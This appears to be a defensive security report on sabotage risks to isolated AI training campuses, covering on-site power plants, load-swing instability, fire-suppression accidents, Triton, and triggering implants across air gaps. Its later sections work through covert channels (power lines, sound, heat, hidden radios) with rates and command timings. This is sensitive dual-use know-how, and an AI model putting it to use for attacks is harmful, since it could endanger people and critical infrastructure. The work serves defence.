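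If the facility network had no outside connection, Shodan could not find its controllers and manufacturers could not log in from their offices. TrendAI's figures would not apply. The owner would lose some help with maintenance, since the manufacturer could no longer detect remotely that a pump was wearing out.

Isolating the campus network would not change the physics or the protocols. Because the protocols lack authentication, a technician's infected laptop or one altered device inside the campus could send commands to every controller it can reach. Isolation may make this worse if the owner concludes that nobody needs to check commands on the internal network. Uptime Institute's finding also applies here, because a USB drive carried in for a routine report crosses the air gap, as one did at Natanz.

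An air-gapped site can also keep the connection between its BMS and its servers. NVIDIA now offers its cluster management software, Mission Control, for such sites. Mission Control and the BMS exchange messages so that each can report a leak to the other. NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption between them, but neither would stop a false leak report from a BMS that the software already trusts.

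A one-way gateway would let the cluster managers receive the building's temperatures without being able to send anything back. It would also block leak warnings from the servers to the BMS, but the owner could send those over a wire that carries only an on or off signal. A similar wire from a flow switch, a mechanical device that trips when coolant stops moving, could cut a rack's power without involving the BMS. Like protective relays, these switches would need regular testing.

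## What risks do on-site gas turbines and batteries add?

Many new AI campuses have their own power plants, which can reduce or end their dependence on the grid. But these plants also add controllers that an attacker could compromise, and a small power system is easier to destabilize than a national one.

### Why AI companies build power plants

Data centers install on-site power mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can now take up to seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center and power projects. Some grid operators also want large customers to bring their own power. Song and colleagues report that Ireland's operator has required this since December 2025 for data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more.

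AI companies can afford to pay to get power sooner. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a plant for one gigawatt of off-grid computing costs about $5 billion, and that the same computing can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to models. Cleanview's estimate of that revenue is much lower, at $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt, but on either estimate a delay of several years would lose more revenue than the plant costs.

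By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centers, with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts. Of that, 15.8 gigawatts were under construction and 4.9 were operating, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). In August, AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) had cited a Cleanview analysis that put operating capacity at about 2 gigawatts, so either several plants started up in the autumn or Cleanview changed what it counts.

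The first two examples below come from Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, and the other two from Holbrook and colleagues.

| Campus | On-site power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis area | 1,500 MW from nearly 60 turbines | Operating |
| Vantage, Virginia | Eight gas turbines | Sole supply since September 2025 |
| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | Over 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each | About to start in September 2026 |
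| Google, Armstrong County | 930 MW of off-grid turbines | Planned |

Engineers call such plants "behind the meter" because they are on the customer's side of the grid meter. Some campuses have no grid connection, and others have one too small to replace the plant. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generation and permission to import 250 from the grid. If the plant failed, the data center would have to shed at least 750 megawatts of load, so an attacker who disabled the plant could stop most of the computing without touching the grid.

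### The extra controllers

A gas turbine or engine has a controller that adjusts the fuel to hold the machine at the right speed and shuts it down if it spins too fast, vibrates too much or overheats. An attacker who took over the controller could easily stop the turbine. Wrecking it would be harder if the overspeed and vibration protection ran on separate hardware. Turbine manufacturers commonly offer remote monitoring, which an isolated campus would have to give up or receive through a one-way gateway.

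Large batteries need two kinds of controller. A battery management system, which is separate from the building management system, measures the cells' voltage and temperature and disconnects them before they overcharge or overheat, since a failure can start a fire. The other controller is in the battery's inverter, and its firmware sets how quickly the battery responds to a change in demand. One of Reuters's unnamed sources said some Chinese batteries contained undocumented cellular radios.

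A microgrid controller coordinates the site's power sources, controlling which generators run and when the batteries charge. If the campus has a grid connection, it may also manage the switch to and from the grid. Because it can command every power source on the site, it is probably the most useful device in the plant for an attacker to control. But the plant doesn't have to depend on it from moment to moment, because generators can share a load on their own if each one supplies slightly less power as the frequency rises and slightly more as it falls.

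The AI company may not run any of this equipment. Holbrook and colleagues describe firms such as VoltaGrid that sell a guaranteed supply of power under long contracts instead of selling generators. The company that rents the computers must then rely on another firm's staff, passwords and remote connections. The supply chain is also growing. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in the year to September 2026. The Abilene plant alone combines turbines from GE Vernova and Solar Turbines, according to Jones Walker's *Turbines At The Fence Line* (2026). A mix of makers reduces the risk of a shared flaw but gives the security team more firmware to check.

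### Why training makes demand swing

When thousands of GPUs train one model, each processes its own share of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* points out that this also happens across several campuses if one training job spans them. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) add in *EasyRider* that power can fall from peak to idle within milliseconds, and that starting or stopping training and saving checkpoints also cause swings.

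Public measurements are scarce. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet published data from the newest sites, though grid monitoring had linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings of between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. It also calculates how large they could be. An H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. With a power supply that is 90 percent efficient, the difference for 100,000 of them is:

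100,000 × (700 − 100) watts ÷ 0.9 ≈ 66.7 megawatts

This is a worst case because it assumes that every GPU goes fully idle at once. But without smoothing, even a fraction of that change would break the rules on some grids. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator limits data centers to changes of 10 megawatts a minute.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says the regulator has also seen significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

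### Why an island is harder to keep stable

Generators on an alternating-current system must produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. If demand suddenly falls, the generators speed up and the frequency rises, and if demand jumps, they slow down and it drops. The energy stored in their spinning parts limits how fast this happens, which gives the fuel controls time to respond. On a large grid, millions of customers switch equipment on and off at different times, so most changes cancel out. An off-grid campus has one customer, whose GPUs raise and lower their power use together, so the changes add up.

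A simple formula gives the initial rate of change:

change in frequency per second = (imbalance ÷ generating capacity) × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia)

Inertia is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply the generators' full output. With 3 seconds of inertia and a normal frequency of 60 hertz, a 66.7-megawatt imbalance would change the frequency by about 3.3 hertz per second on an island with 200 megawatts of generation, compared with less than 0.01 hertz per second on a grid with 100,000 megawatts. Generators normally disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency moves more than a few hertz, so the imbalance on the island would have to be corrected within about a second.

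This gives an attacker some indirect ways to cause a blackout. If a battery normally absorbs swings in power demand, disabling it would expose the turbines to them, and an ordinary training run could then shut the plant down. A false coolant leak alarm that stopped several rows of servers would suddenly cut the load, and the turbines might speed up and disconnect, which could cut power to the whole campus.

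### How operators smooth the swings

Meta has published the most detailed account of a full-scale fix for power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, where synchronized training caused large site-wide power swings. Such swings can threaten the grid's stability and may damage power equipment, the researchers warn. They used a program that runs filler calculations on the GPUs whenever the real work pauses. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, and it backs off when it would interfere with training. On the full cluster, it removed the power pulses caused by training and slowed applications by less than 3 percent.

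The program wastes electricity, and it runs on the servers, so anyone who could switch it off could bring the swings back. Hardware avoids both problems. Jensen and colleagues put filters and a small energy store in the rack, which requires no change to the training software. However, they tested this only on a 10-kilowatt prototype, a small fraction of what an AI rack draws. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) discusses batteries and also supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it very quickly.

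Using both methods makes sense for security, because an attacker would then have to defeat both the training software and the electrical equipment.

### Bit2Watt

Training disturbs a power system by accident. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, asked whether an ordinary cloud customer could disturb one deliberately by running programs on rented GPUs, without special access to the servers or the electrical equipment.

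Researchers tested six models of GPU and made the power use of one model rise and fall up to 6,000 times a second, thousands of times faster than training does. In a room with about 100 GPUs, changing the supply voltage by more than 10 percent changed power use by only about 1 percent. A load whose power use stays nearly constant draws more current when the voltage falls, which pulls the voltage down further.

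The researchers then built an 8-kilowatt test system with six GPUs, a UPS, a battery and a solar inverter. The servers' power supplies absorbed most of the fastest variation, but the ripple in the UPS's internal direct-current supply rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the recommended limit. The researchers calculated that the extra current could overheat equipment or trip its protection, but they do not report that the UPS failed or shut down.

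The alarming numbers come from simulations. In a 1-megawatt local system that drew 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar inverters, 1,000 GPUs distorted the current by 46.8 percent, compared with a guideline of 13 percent. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow until something limits them or disconnects. In a simulation of the European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2 percent of the load cascaded until 81 percent of the load was lost.

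These simulations assume that all the GPUs change power at exactly the same moment. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve and estimate that small timing errors would weaken the attack by about a fifth. Going from six GPUs on a bench to a European blackout is also a very large extrapolation. The evidence for the effect on the UPS is stronger, because the team measured it on real equipment.

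Bit2Watt applies only partly to an isolated training campus. Such a campus has no outside customers, so an attacker would need an insider or a way to tamper with the cluster's jobs. Most on-site plants also burn gas, and their heavy spinning generators resist disturbances better than solar inverters do. But batteries and fuel cells also need inverters, and Google plans 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

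### A coordinated attack on a microgrid

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with more access, who can make small changes to the control settings of solar inverters, read measurements from the power system, and send requests to the AI service as any user could. The requests make the servers work harder and draw more power.

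The researchers simulated a solar farm, a battery, a grid connection and an AI data center that used only about 20 to 25 kilowatts. Only the data center's electrical response was based on a real data center, using measurements from a university. The altered settings and the extra demand could together make the simulated system unstable, but neither did so alone.

The attack's success depended heavily on timing. Yu and colleagues checked each of the 7,200 minutes in five days, varying the solar output and the servers' response. The combined attack worked under at least one set of assumptions in 66 percent of those minutes, but under at least 90 percent of the assumptions, weighted by likelihood, in only 41 minutes. During one of these windows, the inverter's frequency swung between 37.80 and 61.35 hertz on a 50-hertz system. In the case they tested outside these windows, it stayed between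 49.79 and 50.65 hertz.

A real plant's protection should disconnect equipment well before the frequency reaches 38 hertz, so a blackout would be more likely than a wrecked inverter. An isolated campus would also not accept requests from the public, but its workload still changes when jobs start and stop, so an attacker who had already altered the inverters might only have to wait for a suitable moment. The owner can reduce this risk by regularly comparing the inverters' settings with a copy stored elsewhere, though compromised firmware could report false settings.

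### Do grid security rules cover these plants?

In the United States, NERC writes mandatory cybersecurity rules for the bulk power system, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes that system as the facilities and controls needed to run an interconnected transmission network, and the electricity from generators needed to keep it reliable. A plant that never connects to the grid seems to fall outside that definition, but one that runs alongside the grid or exports power to it may be covered, depending on its size and role.

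Regulators are starting to regulate data centers directly. On July 16, 2026, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to write registration rules for large computing loads along with the new standards, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). Under the draft criteria in NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), a site would have to register if it used at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts and had more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Registered owners could face mandatory standards, audits and enforcement, according to National Law Review. Until then, the alert binds only companies already registered, such as utilities, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

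A campus with no grid connection would not meet the draft criteria, however large it was. This exclusion is reasonable because the rules are meant to protect the grid from the campus, but it leaves off-grid sites with the fewest outside checks on their turbine and battery controls. Even a registered campus might have to secure only the equipment that could affect the grid, which would probably not include its pumps. An AI company that wants CIP-level protection for an off-grid plant will have to require it in the contract with the plant's operator.

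### Is a campus safer with its own power?

An off-grid campus would keep running through a regional blackout, whether the cause was a storm or an attack. The line faults in Virginia would not have affected it. The owner can also inspect and guard a plant on its own land, but not hundreds of miles of transmission line.

But the campus now depends on one plant and usually on someone else's gas pipeline. OpenAI's engines in Texas total more than 2,100 megawatts for 1,400 megawatts of computing, so the site could lose many of them and keep running, but a flaw in their shared control software could stop them all. Holbrook and colleagues have seen developers plan for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime off the grid, which allows about 88 or 9 hours of outage a year, and expect a grid connection to cut that tenfold.

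The safest arrangement is probably an on-site plant plus a grid connection large enough to power the whole campus, because an attacker would have to disable both. The benefit would be much smaller if one microgrid controller could disconnect both sources. Before a long training run, the owner could switch that controller off and check that the generators and batteries still match changes in demand without it.

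## Can fire suppression and safety systems damage what they protect?

The turbines, batteries and server halls on a campus all have protective systems that stop a machine when something goes wrong or put out a fire. These systems can do harm by acting when nothing is wrong, as when a false alarm fills a server room with gas, or by failing to act during a real fire or fault. Data center accidents provide plenty of evidence about false activation, while the best-known attack on a safety system took place at a Saudi refinery.

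Reducing false gas releases tends to increase the chance of missing a real fire, and vice versa. Suppose a room has two smoke detectors, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm during maintenance work and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real fire. If the system releases gas only when both detectors go off, and their errors are independent, the chance of a false release falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of missing a fire rises to about 1 in 50. If either detector can trigger the release, the two figures swap. Neither arrangement protects against an attacker who controls the panel that reads both detectors.

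### Gas discharges that broke hard drives

Water damages electronics, and server fans suck in dry powder, as the engineer patrobinson (2014) explains in *How a fire suppression system caused more damage than it prevented*. Many data centers therefore fight fires with gas, usually a mixture of nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide. According to the University of Sydney (2017), cylinders store the gas at up to 300 times atmospheric pressure, and releasing it lowers the room's oxygen from around 20 percent to a bit above 10, too little for a fire to burn.

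ING Bank tested the gas fire suppression system at its main data center in Bucharest on September 10, 2016. The pressure was higher than expected, according to Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center*, and the gas leaving the nozzles was louder than 130 decibels, the most the bank's equipment could measure. The noise destroyed dozens of hard drives. Customers could not use debit cards or online banking for ten hours, and DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* cites a figure of more than one million people affected. ING had a backup data center within a couple of miles, but staff had to start its systems from cold and copied the database again before restoring service.

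Three months later, the fire-extinguishing system at a data center in Taastrup, Denmark, went off accidentally. Atea's *Damage in Data Center* (2016) reports that the discharge damaged mainly storage systems belonging to Atea, an IT company that rented space there. Many of them were working again by the next day.

The most disruptive case came on April 18, 2018, when a false alarm released fire-suppression gas in a room that Nasdaq rented near Stockholm. Share trading stopped in Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and the Baltic states. It resumed shortly after 2 p.m., according to BloombergQuint's *Nasdaq Reviews Nordic Shutdown as Regulators Question Backups* (2018), and Sweden had to postpone a bond auction. Nasdaq imported replacement servers. On April 20, Nasdaq (2018) announced that its main trading engine would still be running from the backup site on April 23.

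Broken drives explain only part of that delay. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, later examined Nasdaq's Oslo exchange, which had to be able to resume trading within two hours. *Tilsynsrapport* (2020) says the exchange's internal auditor had already warned that moving to the backup site might take longer, and that the exchange had not followed the auditor's recommendations. Many trading firms also had no automatic way to connect to the backup site. The regulator thought the incident's consequences were similar to those of a cyberattack and that better preparation would help against both.

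### How far noise matters to an AI cluster

A hard drive reads and writes data with a small head that hovers over a spinning disk and follows narrow tracks. IBM researchers quoted by Motherboard say the head can stray less than a millionth of an inch (about 25 nanometers) from the center of a track before reading and writing stop. Loud noise shakes the drive's case, which shakes the head. Older disks had wider gaps between tracks, which may be why operators noticed the problem only recently.

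Siemens, which sells fire protection equipment, found that noise might start to affect drives below 110 decibels. The discharge in Bucharest had at least ten times the sound pressure of a 110-decibel noise, since sound pressure rises tenfold with every 20 decibels. Quieter nozzles should help, and Johnson Controls' *Impact of Sound on Computer Hard Disk Drives and Risk Mitigation Measures* describes some designs. But according to The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018), the operator of Nasdaq's data center was already advertising nozzles with silencers when the noise destroyed drives there, so an owner who relies on such nozzles should measure how loud they are.

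Solid-state drives store data in chips and have no head or spinning disk, so vibration does not affect them in this way. AI clusters mostly use them for the data and checkpoints that a training run needs quickly. The noise from a discharge would probably not damage the latest checkpoint, and training could resume once the room was safe.

Hard drives are still a cheap way to store raw data and older checkpoints. Losing this data might not stop a run immediately, but an isolated campus would have to bring in replacements by hand. A second copy in the same room may be damaged too. The University of Illinois' *ECE 428 Lecture 27* lists a case in which a technician forgot to disable an alarm device before a fire-suppression test, and the siren damaged several disks, including backups.

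### Gas that stops the cooling

A discharge can also shut down a cluster without breaking any drives. On September 29, 2017, fire-suppression gas was accidentally released during routine maintenance at a European Microsoft data center. The air handlers stopped automatically, as designed, to keep the gas in the room, and some servers overheated and switched themselves off. DCD's *Fire suppression accident causes Microsoft Azure outage* reports that staff had the air handlers running and the temperature back to normal within 35 minutes. Customers still had trouble for almost seven hours, because some machines had not shut down in a controlled way and staff had to repair the resulting problems.

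In January 2026, a fire-suppression agent was accidentally discharged at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research center. It set off a gas alarm meant to detect refrigerant leaking from the chillers, and all three chillers in the building shut down. The backup cooling could replace only one of them, so several racks of computing servers overheated and turned off, while the storage racks kept running. The lab's *Time Meeting 01-27-2026* (2026) reports that the first shutdowns happened at 3:30 p.m. and that all computing was back at 1 p.m. the next day. The alarm also kept people out of the building for two hours.

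Microsoft had deliberately linked its fire suppression to its cooling. At Brookhaven, the fire-suppression agent reached the refrigerant alarm through the air, a connection that no network diagram would show. Solid-state storage does not protect against either accident. Liquid cooling would make the loss of air handlers less serious, but losing the chillers would affect liquid cooling too.

### Water and emergency power-off

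Some data centers use sprinklers instead of gas, or use both. Server rooms often have a pre-action system, whose pipes are normally dry. A fire alarm lets water into the pipes, but each sprinkler head stays closed until heat opens it. A false alarm or a compromised fire panel could therefore fill the pipes without wetting the servers. If a head is broken or a pipe leaks, though, the water could ruin the hardware below. Water can also start a fire. Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences* mentions a leak that did so in 2023 at a French data center used by Google Cloud.

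An emergency power-off circuit, usually a button wired to breakers, cuts all electricity to a room so that firefighters and technicians are not near live equipment. It also disconnects spare feeds and UPS batteries, so they cannot keep the servers running. An accidental or malicious activation would have the same effect as any other sudden power cut.

Firefighters can also order an operator to cut the power. On May 7, 2026, a fire broke out in the supporting equipment area behind a NorthC data center in Almere, the Netherlands. The servers were in a separate part of the site, but the fire department told NorthC to turn everything off. The Stack's *Data centre fire knocks IBM's cloud service offline* (2026) says the fire lasted 12 hours and disrupted businesses in several countries, although no one reported damage to servers or stored data.

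### Triton and the refinery that shut itself down

A safety instrumented system is a separate control system whose only purpose is to bring a process to a safe state when it exceeds its limits, for example by closing a refinery's fuel valves when the pressure is too high. Its controllers resemble PLCs, but ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, a US government analysis, explains that they often have several main processors and check themselves for faults. Designers also make them fail predictably, so if the processors stop working, the outputs can still go to a preset safe state.

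In 2017, intruders broke into the safety system of a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, which Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies as Petro Rabigh. They reached the computer that engineers used to program the Schneider Electric safety controllers, and used it to try to reprogram them with malware now called Triton. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* says investigators from the security company Mandiant linked the shutdown to the program code in the redundant processors. These processors are supposed to run identical code, so a controller treats a mismatch as a fault.

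A US indictment from June 2021 accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked at a Russian defense ministry research institute, of taking part in the Triton attack. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that Triton could make the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, but instead caused a fault and two automatic emergency shutdowns. No court had tested these allegations when the department published them.

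Investigators doubt that the intruders wanted a shutdown. Mandiant, as quoted in Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, pointed out that they could have stopped the plant with a simple halt command. Wylie makes the same point in *TRISIS Takeaways* and thinks they meant to combine Triton with an attack on the plant's ordinary controls. Mandiant had only "moderate confidence" that the intruders were developing a way to cause physical damage, according to The Washington Times (2017). Robert Lee, head of the security company Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek. Mandiant's wording fits the evidence better, because disabling a refinery's safety system endangers workers but does not establish that the intruders wanted to kill them.

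Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that they had found the same group inside a second facility. Prosecutors also allege that Gladkikh and others tried and failed to hack an American refinery owner in 2018.

Shutting down was the right response at the refinery because it protected people and equipment, but at an AI campus a shutdown may be all the saboteur wants. A safety controller that reacts to tampering by stopping a gas turbine would save the turbine, but the cluster might lose power. The owner needs enough spare generation that a safety system can stop a turbine without interrupting the computing.

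### How separate are the safety systems?

A data center's fire panel is normally separate from the building management system (BMS), with its own processor, backup battery and wiring to the detectors and gas valves. It can report an alarm to the BMS through a contact that is either open or closed. The BMS then displays the alarm but cannot cancel it or release the gas. Leak detectors may also have their own panel, and a hardwired power-off button needs no software. Under this arrangement, an attacker who took over the BMS could stop the cooling but not disable the fire protection.

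Carcano (2018), in *TRITON*, recommends putting a safety system on its own isolated network but notes that companies sometimes connect it to the plant's control network to share data, simplify maintenance or save money. Leak protection in NVIDIA's newest racks is even less isolated because it relies partly on the building management system.

There is a safety argument for some integration. Stefano Valdrighi, then a director at Siemens, argued in 2015 that fire protection often fails where detection, alarm, control and extinguishing equipment meet, even when each part works. He wanted these parts to communicate and preferably to come from one supplier (Lee, 2026, *Keeping business flowing*). Siemens sold such systems and stood to gain from this advice, but Carcano also considers a mixture of suppliers in the safety layer a risk. However, with a single supplier, as with identical UPSs, one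 flaw could affect the whole chain. Fire equipment can be well integrated without accepting commands from the BMS, which only needs to receive its alarms.

### Outage, lost storage or a spreading fire?

A compromised fire system would most likely cause an outage. Accidental discharges have repeatedly interrupted computing, sometimes for most of a day. An AI cluster is less likely than a bank to lose storage because its solid-state drives withstand the noise of a discharge.

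Disabling suppression to let a fire spread is harder, since the attacker also needs a fire. Lockton's *Data centre fires* describes fires in data centers as rare. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a worsening trend, but its headline figure combines fires with power failures, so it doesn't show whether fires alone have become more common.

A spreading fire is unlikely but would do far more damage. In June 2026, a fire in Delhi burned server racks in a data center hall, and one customer feared it had lost more than 20 years of data. Reuters' *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted* reports that local fire authorities said the fire began in lithium battery units, and that the operator believed the damage was limited to one hall. The 2025 fire in Daejeon, South Korea, also involved batteries near servers,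 and Uptime Institute (2025) describes cascading failures in suppression and containment. Suppression gas cools a room only slightly, so it may not stop a battery from reigniting. Fire-resistant walls between batteries and servers are a better safeguard against sabotage because no controller can switch them off.

Regular testing can reveal a disabled fire panel, but the discharge in Bucharest happened during a test and the one at Microsoft during maintenance. Staff can avoid that risk by disconnecting the gas cylinders before checking that smoke at a detector produces a release signal at the valve.

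## How could an implant inside an isolated campus be triggered?

An implant hidden in a fire panel, a UPS or a pump controller needs a trigger. On a campus with no outside connection, the trigger can be built into the implant, as it was with Stuxnet at Natanz, or it can be a signal that crosses the air gap.

### Triggers that need no message

The simplest trigger is a date. Many controllers have a clock for time-stamping alarms, and altered firmware could compare it with a stored date. The attacker has to choose that date at the factory, without knowing when the campus will open or what will be training there when the date arrives.

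Construction delays don't affect a trigger based on running hours, because the count starts only when the machine does. Pumps, chillers and generators commonly record their running hours for maintenance. But machines on one site seldom run for the same number of hours. A pump that runs continuously reaches 10,000 hours in about 14 months, while a spare that runs a quarter of the time takes more than four and a half years. The pumps would therefore fail one after another, and the spares would probably still work when the first one failed.

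An implant triggered by an operating condition is more likely to act at a moment useful to the attacker. A cluster that draws nearly full power for weeks is probably training a large model, and a UPS matters most during a grid failure. But the condition may occur too early or in the wrong place. The owner might simulate a grid failure before the site opens, or another customer with the same equipment might have a real one, and engineers who investigate the resulting fault could find the implant.

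With any of these triggers, the attacker gives up control over timing. A state might want to save sabotage for a crisis, or for the last weeks before a rival finishes a model, and it can't know either date years ahead. Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) point out in *HVACKer* that attackers generally lose control of malware once it is inside an isolated network, and that those who want to destroy something may want to choose exactly when.

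An attacker who can't reach the implant can't call the sabotage off. Even if relations between the two countries improve, the fault will still take effect, and investigators may trace it to the state responsible. The attacker may also never learn whether the sabotage worked. A campus-wide blackout would be hard to hide from the grid operator, but people outside would not notice chips slowed by warm coolant. If the campus sends readings to a manufacturer through a one-way gateway, an attacker with access to those readings could follow the result but still couldn't send a command.

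Owners can look for simple triggers by taking a spare controller off the network, setting its clock forward and simulating a grid failure. This test would miss a trigger based on a condition nobody thought to simulate.

### A hidden radio

A hidden radio would let the attacker choose when to trigger the implant. If the radio were a cellular modem, like those Reuters's sources described in Chinese batteries, the attacker could send a command from another country and perhaps get a reply.

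Metal shielding weakens radio signals in both directions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states, calls for radio shielding around the areas that hold protected systems and bans wireless devices inside them. The shielding is meant to keep signals in, but it would also make it hard for a modem inside to reach a cell tower. Chillers, cooling towers, generators and transformers often stand outdoors, beyond the shielding, where a hidden modem would have normal reception.

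Spectrum monitoring uses radio receivers to look for unexpected transmissions. A cellular modem has to transmit to join a network, so a monitor near the equipment has a fair chance of detecting it, especially if staff leave their phones outside. The monitoring has to be continuous because a modem may be switched off most of the time. Monitoring would probably miss a radio that only receives, since such a radio emits very little, so the owner would need shielding or a physical inspection as well. An attacker using a receive-only radio would get no confirmation that the command had arrived.

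In their 2015 talk *Air-gap Limitations and Bypass Techniques*, Kasmi, Lopes Esteves and Valembois of France's information security agency warn that switching off a radio in software is not enough, and that a hardware switch may not be either. They say the radio has to be removed from the machine, which is good advice but only covers radios the owner knows about.

### Signals through the wiring

Without a radio, an attacker might use a covert channel, which sends signals through something not meant for communication, such as a power line, sound or heat. Much of the published research comes from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and most of it is about stealing data.

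*PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) describes malware that sent data out of an infected computer through its power supply. The malware varied how hard the processor worked, which changed the current, and a sensor clamped around the power cable picked up the changes. With the sensor on a desktop PC's cable, the data rate reached 1,000 bits a second without errors. A server reached 100 bits a second without errors, but at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong. With the sensor on the electrical panel supplying the whole floor, the rate fell to 10 bits a second because other equipment on the circuit added noise.

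PowerHammer requires malware on the computer and physical access to the wiring. Heavy calculations on the same machine caused many more errors, and servers in a training cluster run such calculations nearly all the time.

Kasmi and his colleagues used radio interference to send messages to malware already on a computer. The interference disturbed the computer's temperature sensor, and the malware read the message in the false temperatures. The interference could travel through the air or along the power wiring, which extended its range and needed little power. They expected a rate of 2.5 bits a second and listed ranges of more than 5 and more than 30 meters. Stronger interference sometimes sped up the fans or made the computer restart, which staff might notice.

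Lopes Esteves and Kasmi later sent silent voice commands through the power network to smartphones plugged into it (*Remote and Silent Voice Command Injection on a Smartphone through Conducted IEMI*). A signal sent inward along power wiring can therefore reach a device not designed to receive it.

A protective relay or UPS already measures the incoming voltage, so an implant in one might not need an extra receiver. None of these experiments tested that possibility. A signal from outside the campus would have to pass through at least one transformer and stand out against a load that can swing by tens of megawatts. A campus that generates all its own power has no wire from the public grid to carry such a signal.

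### Sound

In *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016), malware changed the speed of a computer's cooling fans, and an infected smartphone in the same room picked up the difference in sound. This method sent data out of the computer at 900 bits an hour over one meter and 600 over longer distances, up to eight meters. The researchers tested it in a computer lab with seven workstations and the air conditioning running. A data hall is much louder. The researchers note that water cooling would prevent the signal, so liquid-cooled AI servers are poor transmitters.

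Ultrasonic links are faster and work in both directions. Kasmi and his colleagues list one with a range of 19.7 meters and a rate of 20 bits a second. Both computers were infected and had speakers and microphones, which many secure sites forbid.

Other researchers have made sound with ordinary computer parts. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of attacks on air-gapped computers, lists hard drives, CD drives and inkjet printers, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) adds the faint noise of a screen. These methods are mainly useful for stealing data, because they send it to a nearby microphone. To trigger an implant by sound, a saboteur would need a microphone inside the pump controller or UPS, where it has no ordinary purpose and would make an inspector suspicious.

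### Heat

*BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) showed that two infected PCs can exchange signals when one works hard enough to warm the other. The link works in both directions, but only at up to 40 centimeters and at 1 to 8 bits an hour. When the PCs stood side by side, the second warmed by one degree in about three minutes, but in the middle of a room, away from walls and furniture, this took about 25 minutes. In one demonstration, a PC used heat to send its neighbor the commands to aim and fire a toy rocket, so even a very slow channel can be enough to trigger a physical action.

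HVACker is closer to what a saboteur would need, because it sends commands inward from a distance. Mirsky and his colleagues imagined an office whose computers were isolated but whose air conditioning was connected to the internet. An attacker who took over the air conditioning could warm and cool the room by a few degrees, and malware on a PC would read the changes from the PC's temperature sensor. In their test, a PC three meters from the air conditioner in a small office received 40 bits an hour. (The paper's introduction gives the rate per second, but its results show it is per hour.) They suggested sending commands at night, when nobody would feel the changes.

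An AI campus that isolates its training network but not its building management system could have the same weakness. The researchers found that computers with open cases, such as those in server racks, receive signals more slowly than those with closed cases. They planned to repeat the experiment in a server farm.

### How long would a command take?

A command to an implant can be very short. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion possible values, so random noise would rarely produce the right one by accident. At HVACKer's rate, sending it would take:

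32 bits ÷ 40 bits per hour = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes

A few extra bits to mark the start of the message and catch errors would add about ten minutes. The attacker could send the command several times in one night.

| Experiment | Direction | Distance | Rate | Time for 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHammer, computer's cable | Out | Sensor on the cable | 1,000 bits/second | 0.03 seconds |
| PowerHammer, floor's panel | Out | Sensor at the panel | 10 bits/second | 3 seconds |
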